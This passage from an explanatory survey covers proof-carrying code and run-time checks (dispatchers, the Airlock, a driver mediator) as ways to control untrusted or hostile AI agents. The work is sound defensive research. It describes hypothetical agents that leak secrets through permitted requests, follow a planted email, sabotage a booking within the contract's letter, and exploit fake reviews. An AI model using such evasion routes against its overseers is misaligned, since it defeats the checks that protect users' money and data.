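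Several of the guarantees are weaker than the paper's theorems suggest. The theorem about scripts assumes an analyser that never misses an effect, but the published analyser looks for known patterns in the text, so it can miss effects. The definition of containment also counts requests that the dispatcher refuses, and no dispatcher can stop a model from making requests. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that the dispatcher never carries out an undeclared request.

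Metere also calculates that a hostile model could leak log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits per request, where |*D*| is the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities, this is about 3.5 bits. The formula counts only which capability the request names, but a permitted network request can contain a whole password in its web address. Metere acknowledges that the model can also reveal a secret more simply, in an ordinary message to the user, which requires no capability.

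The receiving system repeats all the analyses and uses the supplied results mainly for comparison. Metere describes this as proof-carrying code, but it is closer to the Linux verifier, which reconstructs the argument itself. The receiver also requires a signature from someone authorised to certify skills. The skill's author writes the list of permissions, so the receiver still has to decide whether to grant them, as with npm packages.

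### Checking a repair, a plan or a single action

The word "proof" can also have a looser meaning. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes a prototype in which agents repair data pipelines, the programs that collect and transform a company's data. The evidence for a repair is a set of correctness checks inspired by proof-carrying code. One check might confirm that every order in a repaired table has a customer number. That is useful evidence about today's table, but a saboteur could have made the pipeline fail only on next month's data. A formal proof about the pipeline would have to cover next month's data too.

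Erik Meijer, a programming language designer, has proposed checking an agent's whole plan before the agent starts to carry it out. If the plan is complete before the agent opens any emails, a malicious email cannot add a payment to it. However, the agent is then less able to adapt if, for example, a hotel is full.

Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this by asking for a proof of one action at a time. Their agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its only connection to the outside world. When the agent proposes an action, the Airlock computes the statement to be proved from the contract, a description of what the tool can do and what the agent can see. The Airlock carries out the action only if the agent supplies a valid proof.

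In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights in hotels and a visa. The contract requires that, at every moment,

spending ≤ 2,000 euros
∧ the passport has gone only to the consulate
∧ every booked hotel has a rating of at least 7.

The agency's agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the statement is false and the agent cannot prove it. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 because the Airlock keeps the first result. It then books Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, for 900 euros. Later it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a different address, and that request fails too. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the commission or identify the email as malicious.

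A proof has to cover every outcome that the tool's description allows. Suppose a booking could add a fee of up to 30 euros. With 900 euros already spent, the agent could not book a room for 1,080, because

900 + 1,080 + 30 = 2,010.

The actual fee might be only 10 euros, but the agent cannot rely on that.

The family's contract still allows some sabotage. After paying 900 euros for the first night, the agent could pay another 900 for the second. Both bookings obey the contract, but they leave only 200 euros, which may not be enough for another hotel with a rating of 7. If it isn't, the agent cannot finish the job. The family gets back the 300 euros it deposited to pay the agency, but that money is separate from the hotel budget. A better contract would require the agent to keep enough money for the remaining nights, but someone would have to anticipate the problem.

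The ratings come from a language model, using instructions whose wording both parties fix when they sign. The parties agree to treat its ratings as true, so the contract can cover a question that no formula answers. This also gives a hotel a reason to post fake reviews. If the reviews fooled the model, the agent could book the family a bad hotel and still have a valid proof that its rating is at least 7.

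Unlike the traveller of 1998, the family does not have to trust the computer's owner. Either party or a third party can host the Airlock, and both parties can use remote attestation, a report signed by the hardware, to check which software it is running. They still have to trust that hardware, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools. The deposit could also help Chlipala's buyer and seller of a skill. The Airlock could hold the code and the money, and exchange them only after checking the proof.

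### Checking effects when the generator is hostile

Hu and colleagues consider device drivers, the programs through which a kernel controls hardware such as disks. They imagine a language model that rewrites a driver whenever the hardware or workload changes. They assume the model may be hostile, because someone has compromised its provider, poisoned its training data or planted instructions in its input. A wrong write to a disk can destroy data permanently, so it isn't safe to test the driver on the real disk.

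They list four conditions for a proof to protect the disk: every new version must have a proof, the hardware description must be complete, the tools that compile the proved program must work correctly, and the computer must run the same code that the proof covers. They believe a hostile generator breaks these conditions.

Necula and Lee's method already addresses much of this, because their kernel rejected unproved code and computed the formula from the machine code it was about to run. The incomplete description of the hardware is a more serious problem, because if a disk behaves in a way the description leaves out, the kernel can accept a harmful command that has a correct proof.

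Hu and colleagues therefore let the driver propose commands but not carry them out. A small handwritten program, the mediator, compares each proposal with the kernel's original request. Suppose the kernel asks for eight blocks of data from memory area *B* to be stored on the disk from position 100, and the driver proposes position 200. The memory area is correct, so hardware that restricts memory access does not object. Position 200 is a legal place to write, so a general safety rule accepts it too. The mediator allows a write only if

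position = 100 ∧ length = 8 ∧ source = *B* ∧ slot ∈ *F*,

where *F* is the set of free places in the disk's queue of commands. It refuses the proposal before anything reaches the disk. The driver may choose only the slot. It also has to present a token that works once, so it cannot use one request to write twice.

The mediator can do this only if it knows what each command is for. A disk command specifies whether it is a read or a write. But a file system turns the creation of a directory into several separate block writes, and any one of these could equally be part of a deletion or an attempt to corrupt the disk. The mediator would have to reproduce much of the file system to interpret such a write. Hu and colleagues conclude that the check belongs at the level where requests are still named operations, such as "create this directory".

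The mediator has no effect on timing leaks, and it will enforce a specification even if the specification is wrong. A hostile driver can also make the disk unusable by doing nothing, though the data stays intact. A proof could rule out some of these problems, including timing leaks, and with a suitable specification it could guarantee that the driver eventually responds.

Their paper has no measurements, but the trade-off in running time is simple. Let *P* be the time it takes to produce and check a proof for one version of the driver, and *m* the time that the mediator spends on each command. Run-time checking takes less time overall if a version handles fewer than

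*P*/*m*

commands before the next one replaces it. If, for illustration, a proof takes ten minutes and a check one microsecond, the limit is 600 million commands. At 10,000 commands a second, a driver would reach it in about 17 hours. Rewriting the driver every hour would favour the mediator, and rewriting it once a month would favour the proof.

A consumer can also combine proofs with run-time control. Hu and colleagues accept that verification would make a driver's proposals correct more often, so the mediator would refuse fewer of them. The Airlock controls every action at run time and requires a proof before allowing it.

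### Provable safety and its critics

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of AI systems more capable than people. Under their plan, such systems would find proofs that no person could, and simple programs would check the proofs. Proof-carrying code was one of the plan's components.

Critics reply that many of the properties people care about have no formal definition. It is easy to define formally whether a file name contains two dots, but nobody has a formula for "does not harm anyone". Ciliberto and colleagues concede that a contract can specify the wrong thing, but point out that many contracts cover routine matters such as payments, bookings and access to documents, for which experts could review standard clauses once for everyone to reuse. Where a question needs judgement, the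 parties can appoint someone or something to answer it. This works reasonably well for a travel budget but gives much less support to Tegmark and Omohundro's hope, because a proof that relies on a judge's verdict is only as reliable as the judge.

Another objection is that every proof about the outside world relies on an incomplete description of it. The travel contract limits only the spending that the Airlock records. If a hotel charges 900 euros twice by mistake, the record may show 900 while the family has lost 1,800. Ciliberto and colleagues respond by listing such assumptions and naming who is responsible for each one, so the family at least knows whom to ask for a refund. Hu and colleagues would stop the system as soon as a device reports an outcome that the specification does not list, which limits further damage but cannot reverse what the device has already done.

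Software specifications have gaps too. Kamran and colleagues cite the security researcher Julien Vanegue, who showed that a program with a valid safety proof can still have unwanted effects that its specification does not cover.

Packages that are harmless on their own can also do harm together. Suppose package *A* may read a login token but cannot use the network, and package *B* may use the network but cannot read files. If *A* hides the token in its result and the program passes that result to *B*, then *B* can send the token to a thief, even though each package has obeyed its own permissions.

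A rule like the one for codexui-android's login token can prevent this. If *A* comes with a proof that its result does not depend on the token, *B* receives no information about the token and cannot leak it over the network. So the buyer can protect the whole program by checking its parts separately, but only if somebody has first worked out what the whole program must keep secret.

Sometimes the harm lies entirely in the user's purpose. A fraudster could use the sorting routine to rank potential victims by savings. The routine would meet its specifications for isolation, correctness and timing, and no stricter specification would help, because a hospital needs the same routine to order patients by urgency. Whoever runs the agent's tools could still enforce a policy that restricts what the fraudster's agent does afterwards, such as whom it contacts and which payments it requests.
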